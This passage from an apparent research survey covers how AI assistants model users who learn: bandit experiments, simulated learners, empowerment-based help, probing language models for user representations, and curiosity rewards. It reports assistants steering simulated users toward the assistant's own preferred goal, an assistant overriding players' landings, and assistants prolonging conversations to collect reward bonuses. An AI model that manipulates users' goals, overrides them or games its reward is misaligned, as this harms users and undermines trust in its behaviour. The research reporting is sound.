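| Noisy uncertainty bonus | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.46 | 0.24 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

An ε-greedy learner gained about two successes when the assistant modelled them correctly and lost about four when it treated them as noisily optimal. Assuming the wrong kind of learner could be just as harmful. The assistant that expected an ideal learner made five of the six users worse off. The one that expected an ε-greedy learner helped everyone except the Gittins learner, so ε-greedy is the safest of the three fixed assumptions in the table when the user's rule is unknown. That may not carry over to people, who seem to combine several of these rules and change the mix from task to task.

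Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the assistant moves first and either chooses an option itself or lets the user choose. It learns from the user only when the user chooses, so it also faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The trained assistants first tried the options evenly so that the user could form a good estimate of each, then watched what the user chose, and finally chose the option the user seemed to prefer. An assistant trained on a noisily optimal user skipped the first step, because such a user has nothing to learn about the options.

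For the analyst, this would mean a few weeks of alternating between drafts and outlines, a few weeks of free choice, and then one fixed method. Fixing the method makes sense in a game with a known end and fixed rewards, but the analyst's skill with outlines may still be improving, and an assistant that has stopped watching would miss the improvement.

Each of these simulated users also follows a fixed rule no matter how the assistant treats them. A real analyst who keeps getting something they did not ask for may start to exaggerate their requests or stop making them. In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) argue for treating the user and the assistant as two decision-makers who each adapt to the other. They note that the general problem is computationally intractable, so researchers have to simplify it. A common simplification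 is to assume that the user follows a known, fixed rule.

### Users who avoid risk or forget

Later work adds more human traits to the simulated user. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, model a learner who gives losses more weight than gains and overestimates small probabilities. Unlike the assistant in the original problem, theirs sees which type of reward the user received, but not how much the user values that type.

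The assistant knows exactly how the user distorts rewards and probabilities. It looks for values that would explain the user's past choices under that distortion, removes the distortion, and chooses the option that then looks best. Koller and colleagues ran 300 simulated games of 300 rounds each in two settings. The riskier of two options had the higher average reward in one setting, and the safer option did in the other.

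| Who chooses | Average total when the risky option is better | Average total when the safe option is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased learner | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Risk-averse learner | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Risk-averse learner with assistant | 84.1 | 159.2 |

When taking risks was the better strategy, the assistant recovered only about 12% of the loss caused by the bias, and the improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.058$). When caution was the better strategy, the assistant made the user slightly worse off, and this difference was statistically significant. These results are weak given that the assistant knew the exact form of the bias, which it would not know for a real person.

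It is also unclear whether an assistant should correct a user's risk aversion. Koller and colleagues treat it as a distortion of what the user really values. But if the analyst would lose their job over one failed report, preferring a dependable method is reasonable, and an assistant that removed the "bias" would work against what the analyst wants. The analyst's choices alone would look much the same whether their caution was a distortion or a reasonable preference.

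Forgetting is easier to classify as a limitation. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who chooses well given what they remember, but who forgets over time. In the simulated task, the user sees an object in one room of a small maze and must then walk to the end of a corridor marked with the same object. At every step, each stored memory of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.4$, a single memory has an 8% chance of surviving five steps. With three memories of the same age, the chance that at least one survives is 22%.

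The user's behaviour varies with $\theta$. With perfect memory, the user looks once and walks straight to the right end. At $\theta = 0.4$ they look several times before leaving, and at $\theta = 0.7$ they set off, forget, and go back to check. With no memory they guess without looking. The user who goes back is recovering something they already knew, though they seem to be exploring. An assistant that mistook this for curiosity might offer something new when a reminder would help more.

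The assistant estimates $\theta$ from the user's movements. It keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After each move, it gives more weight to the combinations that would have made that move likely. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Neighbouring levels of forgetfulness can produce the same moves, and in one example the assistant took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6.

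Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of something they had seen for a small penalty, and telling them where to go for a larger one. With users at $\theta \le 0.3$, it rarely intervened. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some direct advice, often just before the decisive turn. With users at $\theta \ge 0.9$, it mainly gave direct advice, because they would probably forget a reminder at once.

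These results again come from simulated users, who are modeled as unusually cooperative. They always believe reminders, and they follow advice whenever they are uncertain enough. The assistant also knows the maze and the correct destination. In the report case, an assistant could remind the analyst that they worked from an outline in March, but it could not remind them how the meeting went unless someone had told it.

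### Tests with people

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, came closer to helping real learners. Instead of assuming a learning rule, they estimated one from people's behaviour. Their model assumes that at each moment the user acts noisily optimally given a current belief $\theta_t$, for example about how a machine responds to commands. That belief changes with what the user sees:

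$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_0, \text{everything seen and done so far})$$

The researchers used a neural network for $f$ and trained it to make the observed actions as likely as possible. They never observed the beliefs. To keep the calculations manageable, they approximated the machine's response to commands as linear and the user's costs as quadratic.

The assistant then plans with the user's belief as part of the situation it can change. In the teaching task, it tries to bring that belief close to the truth $\theta^*$ while altering the user's commands as little as possible. Its reward is

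$$-\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

where $u_H$ is the user's command and $u$ is the command that the machine carries out, an equal blend of the user's command and the assistant's. With simulated users, this assistant taught almost as fast as one that knew the true learning rule. In most cases it also stopped interfering once the user had learned.

Human participants used finger gestures to guide a robotic arm around four points on a table. The researchers had altered the arm so that it consistently drifted in one direction. Twelve people first practised without help to provide training data. Ten others then each tried one altered arm with teaching and another without. The teaching assistant began by exaggerating the drift, which made it easier to notice.

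With teaching, participants' commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones ($p = 0.001$), but participants did not feel that they had performed better ($p = 0.689$) or understood the arm better ($p = 0.299$). Asking users whether an assistant has taught them something may therefore not reveal whether it has. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, at about a minute per attempt, were too short for people to notice a difference. The improvement is encouraging, but the study had only ten participants, who had technical backgrounds. The researchers also measured performance while the assistant could still alter the commands, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would last without it.

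The method also depends on knowing $\theta^*$. An engineer can measure how a robotic arm drifts, but nobody can supply the true value of the analyst's preference for outlines. In other simulations, Tian and colleagues gave the assistant a preferred goal and assumed that it knew best. The assistant pushed harder early on until the simulated users adopted that goal, so the same method can change people's goals as well as their beliefs. The researchers also warn that if the model omits one of the user's biases, such as shortsightedness, the fitted model will compensate for it and the assistant may influence the user in unintended ways.

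*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of help in a much larger experiment, in which 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. The assistant narrowed the possible actions to a smaller set, from which the player chose. A bandit algorithm adjusted how much freedom the player had. People with this help did about 30% better than people without it and over 2% better than the AI system playing alone.

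The AI system was much better at the game than unaided players, so it probably accounts for most of the 30%. The additional 2% suggests that people had useful knowledge that the system lacked. However, the experiment measured success at putting out fires, so players did not need to discover what they liked. With an analyst who is still exploring, removing options would also limit what they could learn about. If the assistant removed outlines because the analyst's first one went badly, it would cause the lock-in described earlier.

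*Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit problem in which both partners choose at the same time and the reward depends on the combination of their choices. For example, the analyst might pick the topic of a report and the assistant its format. Each partner sees the other's choices but doesn't always see the reward. Giving both partners a standard strategy can fail because each explores without regard to what the other is doing.

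They propose that the partner who sees rewards less reliably should follow the other. The follower predicts the leader's next choice from recent ones and picks the option that looks most promising given that prediction. In the version they analyse mathematically, the leader makes every choice twice and the follower expects a repeat, so the prediction is right at least half the time. This is enough to keep regret growing only logarithmically. They also tested the method with people, including in an experiment where a person and a robot built burgers together, and report that it improved team performance and that people preferred it. If the user has the better view of the rewards, as the analyst does, the assistant should follow under this method.

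### Enlarging what the user can do

An assistant might avoid the problem of inferring wants by trying to increase what the user is able to achieve. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base such an assistant on empowerment, a measure of how much influence a person's actions have on what happens next. For a person in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $S_T$ is the state it leads to after $T$ steps, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach four has two.

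Du and colleagues compared empowerment with inferring the user's goal. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks trapped a user on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the user wanted to go. When the assistant considered two possible goals, one of them correct, goal inference always succeeded and the user needed 2.6 steps on average. It succeeded in 50% of trials when every square was a possible goal, and in 55% when the assistant considered a short list that left out the true goal. Empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps.

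Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square that the user was trying to reach. The user then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the user's goal, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block, because the block reduced the number of places the user could go.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a difficult computer game in which they tried to land a spacecraft at a marked site. Two assistants helped with the controls, and neither could see the site. One was trained only on whether landings succeeded, while the other also received a small bonus based on a rough proxy for empowerment. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first and 33% with the second. They said the second made parts of the task easier, but how much control they felt they had did not differ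 significantly between the two after correction for multiple comparisons.

When the bonus was too large, the assistant overrode the player and kept the craft hovering instead of letting them land, because landing would have greatly reduced the number of positions the craft could still reach. An assistant for the analyst could make a similar mistake by keeping every format and argument open when the analyst needs to finish the report.

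*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a way to estimate empowerment in more complex settings, but tests it only with simulated users. The main risk it identifies is the same conflict, since pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others. It also warns that designers must decide whose empowerment to increase when several people are involved, and that reversing a single sign in the method would produce an assistant that reduces empowerment.

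An assistant that maximises empowerment also needs a user model, because it has to know what the user can do. In the grid, Du and colleagues assumed the user could move to any free neighbouring square. A further problem for learners is that empowerment counts the states a person could reach, whether or not the person knows what those states are like. An analyst who can ask for either a draft or comments on an outline is equally empowered before and after finding out which suits them better, so an assistant that maximised only empowerment would have no reason to help them find out. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which would let an assistant keep the user's options open while it is unsure of their goal and help more directly once it has good evidence.

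## How language-model assistants form and test a model of the user

In the experiments described so far, researchers either wrote the assistant's user model themselves or trained one for a single task. Developers of chat assistants often do neither and instead train a language model to answer requests. The assistant's user model can then be in several parts of the system.

The most obvious place for an assistant to keep information about its user is the current conversation. A language model takes the conversation as input each time it answers, so an analyst who mentions that their manager skips long reports may get a shorter draft a few messages later. That information is lost when the analyst opens a new conversation, unless the system has a stored memory. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it described a list of saved facts that the user can view and delete, along with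 information drawn from past conversations. Later that year, Anthropic gave Claude a memory, a written summary that users can read and edit.

A summary that keeps only conclusions is a poor record of learning. For example, the note "prefers full drafts", saved in week three, omits the fact that the analyst had not yet tried an outline. In *Human-Oriented World Model*, Hou, Mou and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of information about a person: the current estimate of their state, the retained evidence with its dates and conditions, and the patterns of change learned from that evidence. An assistant that tracked all three could revise the note when the analyst's experience changed. Hou, Mou and colleagues propose this as a conceptual framework and have not yet tested it.

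The user model can also be a separate program that reads the conversation and returns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that this user learns best from examples. Developers can check this program directly. A user model is hardest to inspect when it is in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. These places overlap because a stored note becomes part of the input when the system loads it, and the input affects the activations.

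### Reading the user from activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations at the last word. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the assigned attribute. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training.

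They also edited the activations by adding a vector $\hat v$ associated with one value of an attribute:

$$x' = x + N\hat v$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $N$ sets the strength of the edit. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions under two opposite edits, and a stronger language model correctly identified which answer came from which edit 93% to 100% of the time. Some of the changes were troubling. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the assistant offered direct and connecting flights before the edit, but after an edit towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

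The resulting dashboard, TalkTuner, displays the four attributes beside the chat and lets the user change them. In a study with 19 people, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day trip after lowering the socioeconomic setting. Most participants were students or researchers, so the study gives little evidence of how other users would react.

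A high probe score does not establish that a network has a model of its user, because the words of the conversation may already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score $R$ with a floor $F$, the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling $C$, the best score that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

If the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1, for instance, a probe score of 0.97 covers only 40% of the distance between them. Wording alone predicted TalkTuner's labels with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about as well as the probes did. Garg concludes that the probe scores cannot establish whether the network has a user model. The editing experiment is separate evidence because it changed the assistant's answers. But an edit could also work by making the answer fit a style or topic more common in one group's conversations.

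Later work has tried to measure what the network assumes about the user instead of who the user really is. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, infer these assumptions from the network's answers to further questions. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the network names an office in Tokyo, it has apparently assumed they live in Japan. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, on tens of thousands of synthetic examples.

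On real conversations, the decoder correctly identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's assumption about the user's gender 73% of the time. This test covered only gender in the smaller of two models, because Choi and colleagues could not find neutral questions for the other cases. For example, when they asked the smaller model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so the question influenced the answer.

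*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, by Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses a different check. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation, which gives a set of probabilities $b$. A trained map $A$ compresses the conversation's activations $h$ into 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. Another map $B$ adds these numbers to the activations of an identical copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy's answers $\hat b$ are close to $b$, by minimising

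$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \hat b)$$

which measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. Since the copy knows nothing else about the conversation, the 128 numbers must contain what it needs to give the same answers.

The probes' scores in this work also depended heavily on the training data. Probes trained on conversations with explicit cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar conversations but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural ones. (The score combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) Probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations. Editing these numbers changed 78% of one model's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the full activations. But the edits were imprecise and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing a model's inference about the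 user's intent could change whether it refused the same harmful request.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces such inferences to individual neurons, using what it calls a "relatively contrived dataset" of users who state a fact about themselves. Most of this research concerns attributes such as gender or education. An assistant for a learner would need to represent other things, such as that the analyst has used drafts four times and has never used outlines. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) comes closer by proposing Latent Mirror, an interface where users could inspect and edit what a model has inferred about their recurring behaviour over months. This could help users correct mistaken inferences, though learners may not yet know which inferences about their preferences are mistaken.

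### Rewarding an assistant for finding out

Developers can train an assistant to find out more about the user, instead of reading the user model a network has already formed. Wan, Wu and colleagues do this with a method called CURIO in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025). CURIO assumes that each user has a fixed type $u^*$, such as a preferred learning style, which the assistant cannot see. After each exchange, a separate predictor uses the conversation to compute a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability it assigns to the user being of type $u$.

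A training conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The assistant sends a message, and a simulated user replies.
2. The predictor updates its belief about the user's type.
3. The assistant earns a bonus if the predictor now gives more probability to the true type.
4. At the end, the assistant also earns a reward for the conversation as a whole.
5. The training algorithm makes messages that led to higher total rewards more likely.

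In its main form, the bonus for a turn is

$$\gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The total reward also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

Suppose there are eight types, so the predictor starts with a probability of 0.125 for the true one. One good question raises this to 0.4 and another to 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses are 0.275 and 0.4. If the probability then stays at 0.8, further messages bring no bonus. If the bonus at every turn were instead the excess over 0.125, the assistant would receive 0.675 for each extra message, even a pointless one. Wan and colleagues observed this problem in assistants, which dragged out conversations when given bonuses at every turn.

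They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the assistant had to recommend one of eight exercise strategies. Each simulated user had 20 attributes, such as lifestyle and health, and a fixed rule determined the right strategy from them. The assistant recommended the right strategy in 54% of conversations before this training, 68.5% after training with only the final reward, and 87.5% after training with the curiosity bonus. They scored 200 conversations for each version. That is enough to make the bonus's gain of 19 percentage points convincing, but too few to rank the better bonuses, which scored between 84% and 87.5%.

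In the second task, the assistant taught a student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A language model compared each version's conversations with those of an assistant trained without a bonus, and judged which were better personalised and which were better overall.

| Bonus | Wins on personalisation | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true type, paid every turn | 92.1% | 12.7% |
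| Increase in that belief | 57.3% | 28.2% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that belief | 76.0% | 54.4% |
| Increase in the predictor's certainty | 48.1% | 34.8% |

Only the logarithmic bonus improved both personalisation and conversation quality. The assistant without a bonus had an advantage on conversation quality, because its training reward came from the same kind of judgement as the test. Even so, the table shows that better personalisation often came with a worse conversation, which is a reason for designers to be careful.

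The certainty bonus rewards reducing the predictor's doubt about the user's type, even if the predictor settles on the wrong one. Wan and colleagues found that assistants trained with this bonus sometimes insisted on hands-on teaching after the student had asked for stories, which made the predictor more certain of the wrong type. Rewarding belief in the true type avoided this, but someone has to know the true type. The researchers knew it in these experiments because they had written the users.

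Nobody has such a label for the analyst. If the analyst guesses at a preference in week one, the predictor may treat the answer as a stable trait and become confident. Asking about a preference might even create it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed fixed traits and used simulated users for both training and testing. Their results support asking about facts the user already knows, such as an injury that rules out running, but don't show that an assistant can find out what a user has not yet discovered.

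### Simulated students

Developers use simulated people because training takes many conversations and real people learn slowly. A common method is to tell a language model to play a student at a certain level. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, argue that this fails because the model has the knowledge the student is supposed to lack. It either solves the problem anyway or adds a mistake that a real student would not make.

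In tests, language models role-playing as students gave almost every student the same level of ability. On one set of mathematics questions, the simulated students got about 50% right, compared with 83% for real students. On a Brazilian science exam, the simulated students got about 82% right, compared with 39% for real students. Role-playing can make students look either weaker or stronger than they are.

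Jiang and colleagues ask a language model to predict a particular student's next answer instead of role-playing the student. Their system summarises the student's past work and combines it with a matching invented background. It then infers which knowledge the student can use, what mistake is likely, how confident the student is, and whether they will ask for help. Fixed rules turn these inferences into limits on the predicted answer. In one example question, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12, but the system predicted the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real student also answered incorrectly, while three role-playing versions all answered correctly.

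| Test | Share correct, real students | Share correct, simulated students | Agreement on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XES3G5M (mathematics) | 83.1% | 82.8% | 75.2% |
| Eedi (mathematics) | 57.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| ENEM (science) | 39.4% | 38.4% | 63.0% |

Agreement here means that the simulated and real student both got a question right or both got it wrong. The averages are very close, and the system also ranked students fairly well. But on the first test, a program that predicted every answer would be correct would agree with the real students 83% of the time. On ENEM, one that predicted every answer would be wrong would agree about 61% of the time. The simulator estimates a student's overall ability much better than it predicts which questions that student will miss, and a tutor needs those predictions to choose the next exercise.

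These scores also measure ability at the time of the test, not growth. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates growth over a school year of English grammar. The simulated learners study each week, take notes, choose whether to review them, and sit a test each month. Three learners have profiles, which describe a student who wants to understand, one who studies for tests, and one who avoids effort. A fourth learner has no such profile.

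The system carries each learner's progress from month to month in a stored memory of summaries, past answers and reflections, and retrieves the relevant ones at each stage. The learner is therefore more like a student with a well-organised notebook than a person whose memory and skill change with practice. If the system stores a correct rule and retrieves it at the right moment, nothing causes the learner to forget it.

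Yuan and colleagues also set trap questions, which look like practised ones but have a different answer because of a small change in context. The learner told to seek understanding did best on these. The learner without a profile did moderately well on recent material but badly on the traps, while its rating of its own ability rose over the year. The researchers call it a "diligent but brittle Surface Learner". Each profile had only three runs, and the scores fluctuated a lot. The researchers report that the learners behaved in line with their profiles, but the instructions contained those profiles, so this is weak evidence that real students develop the same way.

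### Models in the laboratory tasks

Bandit tasks offer a more direct comparison between language models and people, because researchers can give both the same choices and rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used data from 45 people who chose between two options with fixed average rewards, and from 31 people who chose among four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds. They fitted the same choice rule to people and models:

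$$P(k) \propto \exp\{\beta\,[\,m_k + \phi\,\sigma_k + \rho\,I_k\,]\}$$

As before, $m_k$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma_k$ the uncertainty about it. $I_k$ is 1 if the person or model chose option $k$ last time and 0 otherwise. A higher $\beta$ means less random exploration, a higher $\phi$ means more directed exploration, and a higher $\rho$ means a stronger tendency to repeat choices.

With two options, models that answered without reasoning explored more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. When they reasoned before choosing, their behaviour generally moved closer to people's, and some versions showed more directed exploration than people. Reasoning helped less with four options whose rewards drifted, where the models still showed far less directed exploration than people. Some fitted values of $\phi$ were negative, which means that in those cases the models tended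 to avoid uncertain options.

People also had the lowest regret in the four-option task, although some reasoning models came close. A simulated user could therefore earn about as many points as a real one but explore differently, giving the assistant misleading examples of when people try something new. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may explore differently.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found that three models often stuck rigidly to one of two options. Each model made 100 choices in each of 200 runs. When both options paid out 25% of the time, the models almost always chose the one labelled X first. In the least random setting, they picked the same option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. When one option paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, they chose the better one 95% to 98%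 of the time and seldom switched after a loss.

This rigidity did not necessarily reduce the models' rewards much. If two options give rewards equally often, always choosing the same one loses nothing on average. In the unequal task, the models' best settings earned about 73 to 74 rewards, close to the 75 expected from always choosing the better option. The rigidity becomes a problem when such a model stands in for a person, because an assistant trained on it might learn that the first option a user settles on is the one they will always want.

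The test also limited each answer to a single token, roughly a word or part of a word, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning changed how models explored, so the rigidity may partly reflect this limit. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model, and their estimate of $\beta$ was almost always 5, the highest value they allowed. They interpret this as a real lack of randomness, but the estimate could also reach the limit because the fitted model leaves something out, such as a habit of repeating choices.

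Language models can also mispredict people's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions with a large set of human choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices with the highest expected payoff than people's actual choices were. In a separate comparison, the models' inferences from other people's choices closely matched human inferences, since people also tend to expect others to act rationally. A simulated user may therefore seem realistic to a human judge while making fewer poor choices than real users do. The gambles had stated odds and required no learning, so the study doesn't show whether models also overestimate how well people learn.

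### Why average replies are not enough

A simulator can match the average user at every point and still misrepresent how individuals learn. Suppose the share of analysts who choose outlines rises by 10 percentage points a week, from 20% in week one to 60% in week five. In reality, each analyst who switches to outlines stays with them. The simulator instead redraws each analyst's choice every week, with that week's share as the probability of choosing an outline.

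Real and simulated analysts produce the same weekly averages. But a real analyst who chooses an outline in week three will certainly choose one again in week four, while a simulated analyst will do so only half the time. An assistant tuned on the simulator would learn to treat the week-three choice as weak evidence of later choices, and might go back to offering drafts just after the analyst had found a better way of working. A simulator that settled too early would cause the opposite mistake, teaching the assistant to rely too heavily on an early choice.

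Researchers can test for this with held-out sequences from the same real users. They could fit a simulator to each analyst's first ten weeks, use it to predict the next ten, and compare its predictions with those of simple alternatives, such as repeating the last choice or using that analyst's past average. Hou and colleagues recommend comparisons that separate a person's usual level from their pattern of change and from the benefit of updating the model as new evidence arrives. To test for a pattern of change, researchers can shuffle the early weeks. If the predictions are just as good afterwards, the simulator is probably not using the order of the user's experiences.

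Predicting one choice at a time is too easy a test, because the simulator sees what the user did before each prediction. Centaur's accuracy on held-out participants also doesn't show whether it can reproduce a user's behavior without seeing the user's real choices along the way. A harder test gives the simulator only the early weeks of a user's history and has it generate the rest, including the results of its own choices. Researchers can then compare how often real and simulated users switch after a failure, how long they take to settle on an option, and whether they return to one they abandoned.

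The simulator must also respond correctly when an assistant changes what the user experiences. Records of analysts who always saw drafts first can't show what would have happened if they had seen outlines first. Researchers could randomly vary which option the assistant offers each week and check whether the simulator predicts the difference in later choices. Hou and colleagues point to mobile health trials that use this kind of repeated randomisation to measure the effects of support. One analyst's twenty-week record would be too short for such a test, so researchers would need to combine data from many users while keeping each person's choices in order.

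## Helping now or letting the user learn

An assistant with a good model of its user still has to decide how much to help. A full draft may improve the analyst's report this week, but an analyst who only edits drafts may not get better at building an argument. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. Help that improves the immediate result can leave the learner less capable later, while too little help can leave them stuck.

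The loss of learning is easy to overlook because it shows only when the user works without the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use are much better evidence of people applying skills they already have than of people forming new ones. Controlled experiments can test for new skills by taking the assistant away, but not on the scale at which people now use AI.

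### Estimating a skill

Automated tutors often estimate a learner's skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats a skill as something the learner either has or lacks. It uses four probabilities. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, give these default values:

- The learner already has the skill at the start: $p = 0.25$.
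- A learner without the skill acquires it at one practice attempt: $l = 0.22$.
- A learner without the skill gets the answer right anyway (a guess): $g = 0.2$.
- A learner with the skill gets the answer wrong anyway (a slip): $s = 0.1$.

After a correct answer, the tutor updates its estimate with Bayes' rule and then adds the chance that the attempt itself taught the skill:

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g} = \frac{0.225}{0.225 + 0.15} = 0.60, \qquad 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.22 = 0.688$$

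A wrong answer would lower the estimate to 0.04, but allowing for the chance that the learner learned from the attempt would raise it back to 0.251, almost where it began. Three correct answers in a row bring it to 0.987, above the 0.95 threshold that Noh and colleagues use for mastery.

This model suits the analyst's growing skill with outlines better than a bandit problem with fixed rewards, although its four probabilities leave out forgetting. It also shows how help hides a lack of skill. If the assistant supplies the argument, the analyst might hand in a sound outline 90% of the time with or without the skill. A sound outline is then no evidence of skill, and the estimate stays at 0.25 until the learning step. Noh and colleagues handled this in their data by marking a step incorrect whenever the student took a hint. An assistant that has only the finished outline can't make that correction.

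The dilemma concerns $l$, the chance of learning from each attempt. Suppose it is 0.22 when the analyst works alone and 0.05 when they read a finished answer. After ten reports, the analyst has a 94% chance of having the skill if they worked alone and a 55% chance if they read finished answers. The standard model has only one value of $l$ per skill, so a designer who wants to use it to decide when to help has to estimate a separate value for each kind of help.

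Leaving learners to choose their own practice can also be inefficient. Noh and colleagues simulated learners using data from 261 students. The simulated learners who always chose the skill where a poor result would harm them least spent much more time practising skills they had already mastered. Limiting learners' choices reduced this waste and had little effect on those who already chose well.

### What to show a person who is learning

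Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model the dilemma mathematically in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. Their main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection from test results. An algorithm chooses which tests the doctor sees, and the doctor decides how much weight to give each result. The true risk is $y = c + \sum_i a_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the result of test $i$ and $a_i$ is its true weight. The doctor uses weights $h_i$, which may be wrong but approach the true ones with repeated use.

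If the results are independent and on a common scale, and the doctor knows $c$, the average squared error when the algorithm shows the set of tests $S$ is

$$\sum_{i \in S} (a_i - h_i)^2 + \sum_{i \notin S} a_i^2$$

A test the doctor sees adds error if the doctor misjudges its weight. A test the doctor doesn't see adds error because its information is missing. Noti and colleagues use these weights as an example:

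| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. It should leave out test 1, even though it is the most informative, because the doctor relies on it far too heavily. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's beliefs would show all three tests, giving an error of 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from showing none.

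Now suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests leads to a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Showing only tests 2 and 3 leads to a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns about test 1. From the third patient on, showing all three tests gives a lower total loss.

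The best policy therefore depends on how heavily the algorithm discounts losses for later patients. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which Noti and colleagues call patience, leaving out test 1 gives a total loss of $0.09/(1-\gamma)$, while showing it gives a single loss of 0.25. Showing it is better if $\gamma$ is above 0.64. A slower learner makes more mistakes while learning, so teaching them requires more patience. If each use only halves the doctor's error about the weight, the threshold rises to about 0.70, and if each use removes only a tenth of the error, it rises to about 0.90.

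Noti and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. As patience or learning efficiency increases, the best policy shows more informative tests. They also prove that the algorithm never needs to change which tests it shows. Each test contributes separately to the error, so if a test is worth teaching, the algorithm should start teaching it with the first patient.

In most of these results, the algorithm has the true weights, the doctor's initial beliefs and the rate at which the doctor learns. An assistant rarely has any of this information when helping an analyst. Whoever deploys the algorithm also sets its patience, meaning how much weight it gives to future results, so the mathematics alone can't determine how much quality to give up now to improve the user's skill later.

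### When the tests are related

Test results are often correlated, so a doctor who sees one result will make assumptions about others. In Guan, Raman and Fang's *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), the doctor estimates the missing results from the ones an algorithm shows and applies their own weights to those estimates. A false belief about a test can then cause errors even if the algorithm never shows that test.

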